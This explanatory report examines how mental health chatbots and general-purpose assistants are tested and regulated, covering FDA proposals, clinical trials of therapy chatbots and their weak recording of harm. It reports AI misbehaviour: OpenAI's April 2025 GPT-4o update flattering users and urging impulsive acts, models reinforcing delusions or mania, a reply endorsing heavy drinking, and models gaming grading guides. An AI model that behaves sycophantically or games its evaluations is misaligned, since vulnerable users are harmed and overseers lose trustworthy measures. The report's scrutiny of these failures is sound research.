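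These controls suit an app that gives everyone the same lessons, because a reviewer can read every lesson. A chatbot writes new replies for every patient, so its maker can only sample conversations and have experts grade them, as Kuhlmeier and colleagues did with their behavioural activation chatbot. The warning about standalone therapy also rules out selling a chatbot as the whole treatment, which many companies would most like to do.

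### A cleared product: Rejoyn

Rejoyn is a smartphone app from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in 2024, only for adults aged 22 or over who have major depression, take an antidepressant and are under a clinician's care. Patients do short exercises, such as remembering the emotions on a series of faces, and take brief lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

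In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 386 people to six weeks of Rejoyn or a sham app. A sham control matches the tested product in everything except its active ingredient, so a good one takes up as much of the patient's time and is about as pleasant to use. The FDA says psychiatric trials typically need a sham control because many patients improve on a placebo.

On a 60-point depression scale, scores fell in both groups, but by about two points more with Rejoyn. Most of the improvement with Rejoyn also occurred with the sham, so without that comparison the app would have looked several times as effective as it was.

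The difference met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in one analysis but narrowly missed it in another that included different participants. The FDA expects companies to write their statistical plan in advance because a company that chose its analysis after seeing the data could report only the more favorable result.

The trial provides much less evidence about rare harms. If about 193 people used Rejoyn and none of them had a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6% by the rule of three. For a prescription app, a clinician who sees the patient regularly may catch some of the harms the trial missed, but most people who confide in a chatbot have no such clinician.

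### What the FDA's advisers wanted

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence an AI therapist should need. The panel discussed a hypothetical prescription app, built on a large language model, for adults with depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The committee's advice is therefore not a standard for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, though several members of the public urged the FDA to look at them too.

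The committee doubted that waitlist controls were suitable. In a waitlist trial, one group uses the app while the other waits its turn. People who are waiting know they are getting nothing, so the difference between the groups reflects attention, routine and hope as well as any effect of the therapy. A waitlist control in the Rejoyn trial would have made a difference of about two points look much larger.

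The committee also wanted the analysis to include adverse events and false negatives. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a study, whether or not the product caused it. A false negative here would be a sign of danger that the app failed to recognise. Average depression scores can hide both. If a patient told the app that he planned to kill himself, received a breathing exercise in reply, and recovered anyway, his score would count in the app's favour.

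The FDA then asked about selling the app without a prescription and letting it diagnose depression by itself, which the committee considered much riskier. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee agreed high-quality trials, run by independent investigators over a substantial period, would be important for showing safety. It adds that trials may need to show that the autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement (a non-inferiority test). For children and adolescents, the committee wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists.

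The committee did not say how long a "substantial" period is. Six weeks may be enough to see whether depression lifts, but not whether it returns or whether the patient has come to depend on the app.

Speakers disagreed about how to handle products that keep changing. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team ran a randomised trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, proposed that developers test their products continually and that the FDA audit their methods. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies to study changes in performance before release as well, because he thought the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Jacobson's proposal is more practical for an agency with few staff, but it depends on companies testing honestly when the results could cost them money.

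### An exam, then supervised practice

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is the best indication so far of how the agency might evaluate a chatbot that counts as a device. But it is not guidance, does not change policy, and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts, from giving general information to taking action with no human supervision, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples: suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though the software only provides information.

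The FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat that starts with general information can become directive. For example, a chatbot might begin by explaining what lithium does and, forty messages later, agree that the user no longer needs to take it. That conversation belongs near the top of the scale for consequences and high on the scale for directing action. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The FDA also counts sending too many people to emergency care as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by referring everyone.

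Evaluation before release would resemble the way doctors qualify. The developer would first run benchmarks in up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose when users push against it, and behaving consistently in long conversations. The tests would use the finished product rather than the model alone, which would avoid the differences between app and developer interface that Kirgis and colleagues found. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model.

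The developer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five options, in increasing order of rigour:

- running the device on past inputs from real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a live clinic but nobody acts on its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study with patients, sometimes an RCT

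Only the last option is designed to measure the device's effects on patients. Shadow deployment is especially limited for therapy. A chatbot could read what a patient writes to a human therapist and secretly draft its own replies, but the patient would never answer them. Replayed conversations have the same limitation. This limitation matters little for software that looks for strokes on brain scans, because the software's conclusions don't change the scan.

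The FDA emphasises that not every device would need a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That is reasonable for software that summarises medical records, but it is hard to see how anything other than a prospective study could establish that people get better when a product treats their depression by talking to them.

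The discussion paper leaves other important questions open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper doesn't specify which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that it doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements that would determine their pass marks. She also thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for tests that device makers already do.

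### Less evidence before release, more after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after release, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, strongly supports this exchange and openly says it would save those companies money. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a device and one group of people, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

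The value of the exchange depends on what the company monitors. Arnold & Porter describe repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance, all of which check what the device says. Clinicians who read a thousand replies a week might soon notice that an update had made a chatbot endorse delusions, but they would probably not notice that patients who used it every night had stopped seeing their friends. The advisory committee suggested collecting patients' symptom reports after release, which would help if there were also a comparison group.

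The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, which varied widely in their advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but insists that the word "device" not cover software outside the legal definition. This condition would matter a great deal for general-purpose chatbots, because their makers usually say the chatbots are not intended to treat anything.

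Patient groups, by contrast, have asked for more oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted it for companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. MedTech Dive also reported that in an earlier round of feedback on how AI devices perform in use, patients called for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The discussion paper does little to settle either dispute.

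### A pilot that starts before authorisation

In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had included generative AI products in a pilot that lets patients use devices before authorisation. According to the agency's page, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while care providers use its device in a particular Medicare payment programme. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas, one of which is depression and anxiety.

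By August 21 the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, provides a voice agent that delivers CBT in scheduled 20-minute phone calls. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician oversees the treatment.

The pilot is much more cautious than an ordinary chatbot launch. It covers only clinician-supervised outpatient care and devices without the potential for serious risk. The FDA expects companies to apply for authorisation eventually, and asks them to propose a schedule for reporting adverse events, such as every six months. Care providers must also obtain enhanced consent from patients, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

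The pilot has a serious weakness as a source of evidence, because the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but its published terms don't mention a comparison group. Depression often improves with time, and the Rejoyn trial showed how much patients can improve with a sham. If Limbic's patients feel better after three months, the pilot alone may not show that the voice agent helped. Companies can also ask the FDA to waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review, which makes the enhanced consent more important.

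Few comparable products exist. The FDA said in its 2025 briefing that it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for any condition. Innolitics, however, counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a generative AI device. UpDoc's language model talks to patients, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative AI device.

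### Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany also ask for evidence when a health system decides whether to pay for a product. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to use. Its evidence standards framework sorts digital products by what they do. Software that only helps run a clinic needs little evidence, while software that treats patients needs studies showing that it works and a plan for collecting data once it is in use. The framework guides buyers but does not restrict what companies may sell.

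Germany has an official list of digital health applications, known as DiGA, that doctors can prescribe and public insurers pay for. The maker must already meet the rules for medical devices. For a permanent place on the list, it must also show in a comparative study that patients do better with the app than without it. An app with promising early data can join provisionally, normally for a year, while its maker completes the study.

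Provisional listing resembles the FDA's pilot, but with a fixed deadline and a required comparison. The comparison can still be weak, because the control group may be a waitlist. A larger limitation is that both systems have little influence over a chatbot that people use for free or pay for themselves, since its maker doesn't need money from the health service.

### What carries over to a general-purpose chatbot

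Prespecified endpoints carry over to conversational AI almost unchanged. Before a trial begins, a developer can write down which outcome matters most, how large a decline would be unacceptable and which participants the analysis will include. The same practice applies to tests without human participants, as the wide spread of scores for ChatGPT for Teens showed.

Recording adverse events also transfers well. In a drug trial, investigators record a car accident even if they see no connection with the drug, because the drug may turn out to cause drowsiness. Investigators in a chatbot trial should similarly record that a participant stopped taking medication, lost a job or left a partner, without first deciding whether the chatbot was responsible. One such event means little, but ten in one group and two in the other would be worth investigating.

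This is harder to do after release. US law requires device manufacturers to report certain adverse events, while patients and doctors may report them voluntarily. A chatbot company could make reporting easy for users and their families, but nobody could use the reports to calculate the rate of adverse events without knowing how many went unreported.

Change control may be the most useful idea to borrow. Under a predetermined change control plan, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will check them, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for itself. It might repeat its simulated conversations after every update, but run a new trial with people before adding memory or a romantic persona.

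Companies that build on another company's model need to know when that model changes. Innolitics advises them to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of updates. The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models in a master file. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications if the developer permits it. But the FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose much.

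### What does not carry over

A drug or digital therapeutic has an indication, meaning the condition and the patients it is for. Researchers use the indication to decide whom to recruit and what to measure. Rejoyn's trial, for example, recruited the kind of patient doctors would later prescribe it to. A general-purpose chatbot has no single indication. Someone might use it to fix a spreadsheet in the afternoon and talk about her dead father at night. A developer can test several common or risky uses, but there will always be others.

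Benefits are also hard to weigh against harms without an indication. Regulators allow antidepressants that increase suicidal thoughts in some young people because the drugs treat a serious illness. A chatbot that made a few users more suicidal might also help people code faster, improve their homework and provide company to those who would otherwise be alone. No medical regulator has an accepted way to weigh those benefits against the harm.

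Drugs are also much more stable than chatbots. A tablet made this year contains the same active ingredient as one made ten years ago. A chatbot company can replace the model, the instructions and the safety filters within a few months, and a product's behaviour can change under the same name, as GPT-5's did. Each change makes earlier trial results less informative, and repeating a trial costs much more than rerunning benchmarks.

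Finally, chatbots have no obvious sham version. The designers of Rejoyn's sham could keep the app's format and remove the exercises they expected to work, but in a chatbot the conversation itself may be the active ingredient. A sham that made warm small talk might still relieve loneliness or create dependence, and participants would easily recognise a sham if it conversed badly.

The lack of a sham matters less when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot, because the old version serves as the control and participants need not know which one they have. It is a bigger problem for a company that claims its chatbot treats depression. An educational app or a journal would be a fairer comparison than a waitlist, but participants would know they had not received the chatbot.

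### When people use a product as therapy but its maker does not sell it as therapy

MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models had used one for mental health. The makers of most general-purpose chatbots don't claim that their products treat anyone, so under the usual reading of intended use they don't need the FDA's permission.

The best argument for a medical standard is that a user's risk depends on how she uses the product, not on what the terms of service say. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the advisory committee that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The distinction also puts companies that test their products at a disadvantage. A company that says its chatbot treats depression, and runs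 a trial to prove it, may wait years for authorisation, while a competitor that calls a similar product a friend can launch it immediately.

The legal definition gives this argument some support, because a product's design can be evidence of its intended use. If a chatbot remembers a user's troubles, asks how she feels each evening and leads her through CBT exercises, its maker would struggle to argue that it was intended for something else. The argument is much weaker for an assistant that only responds when someone brings up a problem.

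On the other side, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, told the committee that AI wellness products can be low-risk under existing guidance and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules. His company would benefit from that conclusion, but there are better reasons to be wary of a medical standard. If emotional conversations made a general-purpose chatbot a medical device, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse them. People with nobody else to talk to would lose a source of support, and some would switch to products with weaker safeguards.

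A medical review might also test for the wrong thing. It would assess whether the chatbot treated an illness, but many people who use one for support are not ill and may just want to talk after a family argument. Authorisation could also encourage people to trust a chatbot more than they should. Abrams warned that companies might use it to defend themselves against compensation claims from people they had harmed.

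These are good objections to requiring authorisation, but they don't excuse a company from collecting evidence. Carmakers crash-test their cars because they know some will crash, even though they don't intend it. Similarly, a company that can see from its own data that many people use its chatbot for support should find out whether those users get worse, even though it doesn't have to prove that the chatbot treats anything.

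Companion chatbots should be tested more strictly than general-purpose assistants, even if their makers never mention health. Their designers want users to form a relationship with the product, so emotional support is a central use. Two foreseeable risks are that users will become dependent on the chatbot and that they will withdraw from other people. A trial can measure both in users who have no diagnosis.

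## What have trials of therapy chatbots measured, and how well do they record harm?

Makers of therapy chatbots have more reason than other developers to run clinical trials, because they want to show that their products relieve symptoms. Randomised trials of chatbots that generate their own replies have appeared since 2025, and these trials measure symptoms much more carefully than harm.

### Therabot

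Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the best-known trial in March 2025. They randomly assigned 210 American adults to a waitlist or to Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-curated therapy dialogues. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, the 106 people in the Therabot group received daily prompts to use it. They could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

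Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression. That figure compares their scores with their own starting scores, not with the waitlist group's. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog review of the trial, gives the changes in both groups on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire.

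| Average change in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |

At eight weeks, the waitlist group had improved about half as much as the Therabot group. The 3.7-point difference is still a substantial benefit, and anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

A waitlist is a good way to measure how much people would have improved anyway. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, so many of them feel better a month later whatever they do. But in any waitlist trial, the difference between the groups also reflects the effects of attention, routine and hope. Some people on the waitlist may also have been disappointed or delayed looking for other help, which would make Therabot look more effective than it was.

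A waitlist is more useful for detecting harm. If more people had become clearly worse with Therabot than on the waitlist, access to the chatbot would have been the likely cause.

### The staff behind the chatbot

Trained staff reviewed every Therabot reply after it was sent. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot combined with human review and follow-up.

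Therabot needed 13 corrections, or about one for every 2,100 messages participants sent. Because participants sent an average of 260 messages each, this was also about one correction for every eight participants. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections over a similar period, and few services could afford to have staff read every message. Heinz said after the trial that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

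Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. Jacobson was surprised that people would "almost treat the software like a friend", and Dartmouth reports that use rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Therapists regard a strong bond as a good sign because it helps people open up and stay in treatment. With a chatbot that is always available, the same closeness could also be the start of dependence, and researchers can't distinguish a helpful bond from dependence if they count closeness only as a benefit.

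### Woebot's generative version

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Woebot Health compared two versions of its own chatbot, one that used a language model and one that followed scripted rules. In the autumn of 2023, 160 adults used one version or the other for two weeks. This comparison isolates what the language model adds much better than a waitlist could. All fifteen authors worked for the company, although an outside contractor recruited and randomised the participants.

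In the generative version, a classifier first checked each message for language about harming oneself or others. If it found any, it offered the user a list of helplines and blocked the message from reaching the language model. A second classifier caught off-topic messages. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and further filters checked its reply before the user saw it. Staff had also tested the system by playing 42 invented users.

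No participant had a serious adverse event, or any adverse event attributed to the product. After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of the rules, though they disliked four replies. Three were in Spanish, to someone who had written a message in Spanish. The fourth told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That reply passed the review because the four rules prohibited only medical advice, diagnoses, offensive content and off-topic content. The lack of breaches is therefore little evidence about other kinds of harm.

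The classifier was trained to detect clear intent to cause harm, or recent action, so it might have passed messages from a user who only hinted at suicide straight to the language model. The trial was also small. It recorded no serious events among 81 people, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Campellone and colleagues measured satisfaction, engagement and the bond with the chatbot, but not whether anyone's depression improved. The trial is reasonable evidence that tight controls can keep a language model within a narrow script for two weeks, but not that the product works or is safe for general use. Its 2023 models are also long out of date.

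### Stronger comparisons, smaller benefits

The largest of the newer trials had 540 participants and a more demanding control. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the Limbic Care app with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises. Some of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long. The researchers had expected the app to reduce anxiety and depression more than the workbook, but both fell by similar amounts in the two groups.

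Anxiety fell more among people who chose to do the app's guided therapy sessions, but that may be because they were more motivated. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much the app or the workbook helped.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to the therapy chatbot ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Compared with no chatbot, PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. There were no clear differences on a second depression scale or in anxiety or wellbeing. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and only 39% of its users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. The groups were too small to exclude a modest advantage for either product. However, if a company had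 tested ChatMind only against no treatment, its results would have looked much better, because they would not have shown that ChatGPT had a similar effect on PHQ-9 scores.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, support the same caution. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that chatbots reduced university students' depressive symptoms by 0.41 standard deviations compared with inactive or low-intensity controls. It found no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, but that result rests on only two comparisons, so the question remains open. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a similar benefit for depression and practically none for anxiety.

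*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average improvement of 0.46 standard deviations. It reports a P-value of 0.01, which would normally mean a significant effect, but its confidence interval includes zero. The range it predicts for a future trial is more informative and runs from an improvement of 1.50 standard deviations to a worsening of 0.58. An average across such different products is a poor guide to any one of them. Kuta and colleagues add that meta-analyses in this field often mix generative chatbots with scripted ones, which can't produce the same unexpected replies.

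### What the 16% figure counts

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues (2025) for the claim that only 16% of interventions based on large language models have undergone "rigorous clinical efficacy testing". The sentence that gives this often-quoted figure doesn't state the number of interventions or define "rigorous". An intervention need not be a product that anyone can download, so the figure is not the share of therapy apps on the market that have been tested. A trial can also test efficacy without checking for harm.

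In a review of 132 studies, Gaus and colleagues (2025) found that 16% screened the chatbot's replies for potentially harmful content. Only 18% of the studies involving clients had a protocol for detecting acute risks such as self-harm.

### How researchers looked for harm

A pilot by Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, shows that safety figures can be hard to interpret. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) paid 125 adults to use a prototype for two weeks. An automated classifier monitored the conversations and raised safety alerts for 10 people (8%): five for possible harm to themselves, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. A clinician reviewed each alert within two hours and found that none required a phone call.

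The company deliberately made the classifier sensitive, and some of the alerts came from people talking about panic attacks or the death of a loved one, so the 8% figure is not a rate of harm. It also doesn't show what the classifier missed. It is more useful for planning, because the same rate among a million users would produce 80,000 alerts a fortnight for clinicians to review.

Participants' depression and anxiety each improved by about a third of a standard deviation, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this the chatbot caused. The people with the worst symptoms seemed to improve most. This may be a real effect, or their scores may have been unusually bad at the start and then drifted back towards their normal level.

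The five studies looked for harm in different ways, but all of them excluded some of the people most likely to be harmed. The entry for Therabot's exclusions comes from Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration.

| Product | Whom the researchers excluded | How they looked for harm | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | Staff supervised every reply | 15 safety contacts, 13 corrections |
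| Woebot | People with a suicidal plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year | Monitored chats and surveys, then reviewed every generated reply | No serious or product-related events |
| Spring Health's prototype | People with any suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, or serious mental illness | Automated alerts, reviewed by clinicians | 10 alerts, no phone calls needed |
| Limbic Care | People who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others | Weekly survey questions about safety | No difference in adverse events |
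| ChatMind | People in psychiatric treatment | No separate questionnaire about harm | No adverse events |

Findings of "no difference" and "no adverse events" are weaker than they sound. If 5% of the workbook group in the Limbic trial had an adverse event, the trial could have reliably detected an increase only if the app group's rate was above 11%. In the ChatMind trial, a participant who felt worse would have had to decide that this was worth reporting.

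Earlier studies also recorded harm poorly. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies published by July 2025. Only two, the Therabot and Woebot trials, had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none of the 21 defined what an adverse event was. In most, nobody monitored the conversations. The review rightly concludes that the true extent of harm is unclear, since so few researchers looked for it.

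The missing definition of an adverse event causes confusion between what a chatbot does and what happens to participants. The review itself counts Therabot's inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event, though a participant who ignored it may have come to no harm. Another might stop sleeping after a series of acceptable replies. A trial that counts bad replies and bad outcomes in one total can't show whether the replies led to the outcomes.

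Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles and concluded that whether inappropriate chatbot replies damage users' mental health "remains unresearched". Their list of 22 types of risk and harm, from suicidality to the sudden shutdown of a service, comes only from the 32 conceptual articles, so it reflects experts' concerns rather than observed harm. Another 29 articles studied the use of chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen of these tested chatbots on invented cases or benchmarks, and only two analysed conversations with patients.

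### Why average benefit does not establish safety

Some people can get worse while the average improves. In the Therabot group, PHQ-9 scores improved by an average of six points, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about six points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 16% of Therabot users would have been more depressed after four weeks than at the start. About 3% would have worsened by at least five points, a smaller share than the roughly 10% of the waitlist. These figures are estimates from the averages and standard deviations, not counts of participants.

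Even a lower rate of deterioration doesn't show that the chatbot harmed nobody. Suppose it prevented ten people from getting worse and made three others worse. The total would fall by seven, which would hide the three who were harmed. Researchers would be more likely to find them by reading the conversations of everyone who deteriorated and looking for a common pattern.

In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, participants in the ChatGPT group mostly talked to GPT-4o, and their depression scores improved. GPT-4o was also one of the older models that reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of Transluce's simulated conversations. These findings are compatible because a warm, agreeable chatbot may comfort most people with low mood but be dangerous for someone who is becoming manic. A trial that excludes people with psychosis or bipolar disorder will therefore mainly measure the benefit.

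Excluding the people at highest risk can be the right decision for a first trial. But after an ordinary release, they would get the product without the staff who protected lower-risk participants during the trial.

The trials were also short, with none following people for more than about two months. A meta-analysis of 18 trials by Zhong and colleagues (2024), cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, found no substantial benefit for depression or anxiety three months later. If people keep using a chatbot out of habit after the benefit fades, a short trial will have recorded the benefit but ended too early to detect the dependence.

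### Which harms to measure

A trial should specify in advance how much worse a person must get to count as having deteriorated. A rise of five points on the PHQ-9 is a sensible threshold, since researchers already treat a fall of that size as a meaningful improvement. The trial should report how many people deteriorated in each group as well as the average scores. Researchers need to contact people who dropped out so that the count includes any who deteriorated.

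Trials need a separate scale for suicidal thoughts. Researchers already use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which distinguishes passing thoughts from plans and attempts, to decide whom to exclude. They could repeat it at every follow-up, in both groups, with a clinician ready to respond to the answers. Spring Health's pilot used the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts to screen people out, then tracked depression with the PHQ-8, which omits that question. Its depression scores therefore couldn't show whether anyone developed such thoughts during the study. Alerts from the chat can't be used to compare the groups when the control group has no chatbot, because its members can't trigger any.

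Dependence is harder to measure. Diel and colleagues found that many questionnaires adapt smartphone or social media addiction scales, and that some may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a chatbot to get things done. One questionnaire classified 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, a result that may be due more to the questionnaire than to the users. Researchers should therefore choose the scale and its cut-off before the trial, and also ask about sleep, time spent with other people and failed attempts to cut down. They should ask again a few weeks after access ends, when distress at losing the chatbot would be easiest to see.

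Participants' starting scores for anxiety and depression also matter. In a study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues describe, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

The protocol should also list the most plausible adverse events for a therapy chatbot, such as a participant leaving their human therapist or having a first episode of mania. Inappropriate replies belong in a separate table with their dates, so that readers can check whether they came before the adverse events.

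If a company plans to sell its chatbot without human supervision, staff can still step in during the trial when someone is in danger. But the researchers should record each intervention as a failure of the automated safeguards, even if the participant came to no harm.

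## What do developers test before release today, and what does the law require?

The makers of general-purpose chatbots mostly choose their own tests. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed how much those tests could miss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

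OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good. The safety tests focused on malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results, and users of the new version seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also chatted with the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

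None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good numbers. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI also uses those ratings as one measure in its A/B tests. In a later experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 55% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot over two others, which suggests that this problem is not limited to one update.

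OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately. Each looked beneficial, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the part of the training that had been limiting sycophancy. Developers have to test the finished model to catch such interactions, however carefully they test each change.

The company promised to add a test for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce even small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test results looked good.

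The rollback was the right response to a bad update, but it only restored the previous version of GPT-4o and did not make that version safe. Sophie Rottenberg died more than two months before the sycophantic version appeared.

### New baseline tests in October 2025

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI says ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If the shares have stayed the same, about 700,000 people are in the first group and about 1.5 million are in each of the others.

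These estimates are sensitive to small detection errors. If the detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, false alarms would make up most of the 0.07%. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

The same publication reported that an October update to GPT-5 had made ChatGPT much safer. The table shows how far undesirable replies fell on three measures. The first two compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the third compares it with GPT-4o.

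| | Real conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated figures come from tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. In the psychosis and mania tests, for example, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%.

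All three measures show an improvement, which is good evidence that it is real, but its size is much less certain. The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test in every area. The different comparison model may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to desirable and undesirable behaviour to train the model and to track its progress. A model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in areas the guide doesn't cover.

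More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the chatbot's. The raters agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how many replies they rated undesirable. If they rated half undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If they rated only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be about 0.09 to 0.28.

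The most lasting change was to the release process. OpenAI already tested every new model for its handling of suicide and self-harm, and it now added tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. The default model it had released in August 2025, before these tests existed, later scored 27% on one of them. The tests were deliberately hard, so that score does not describe how the model performed in ordinary conversations.

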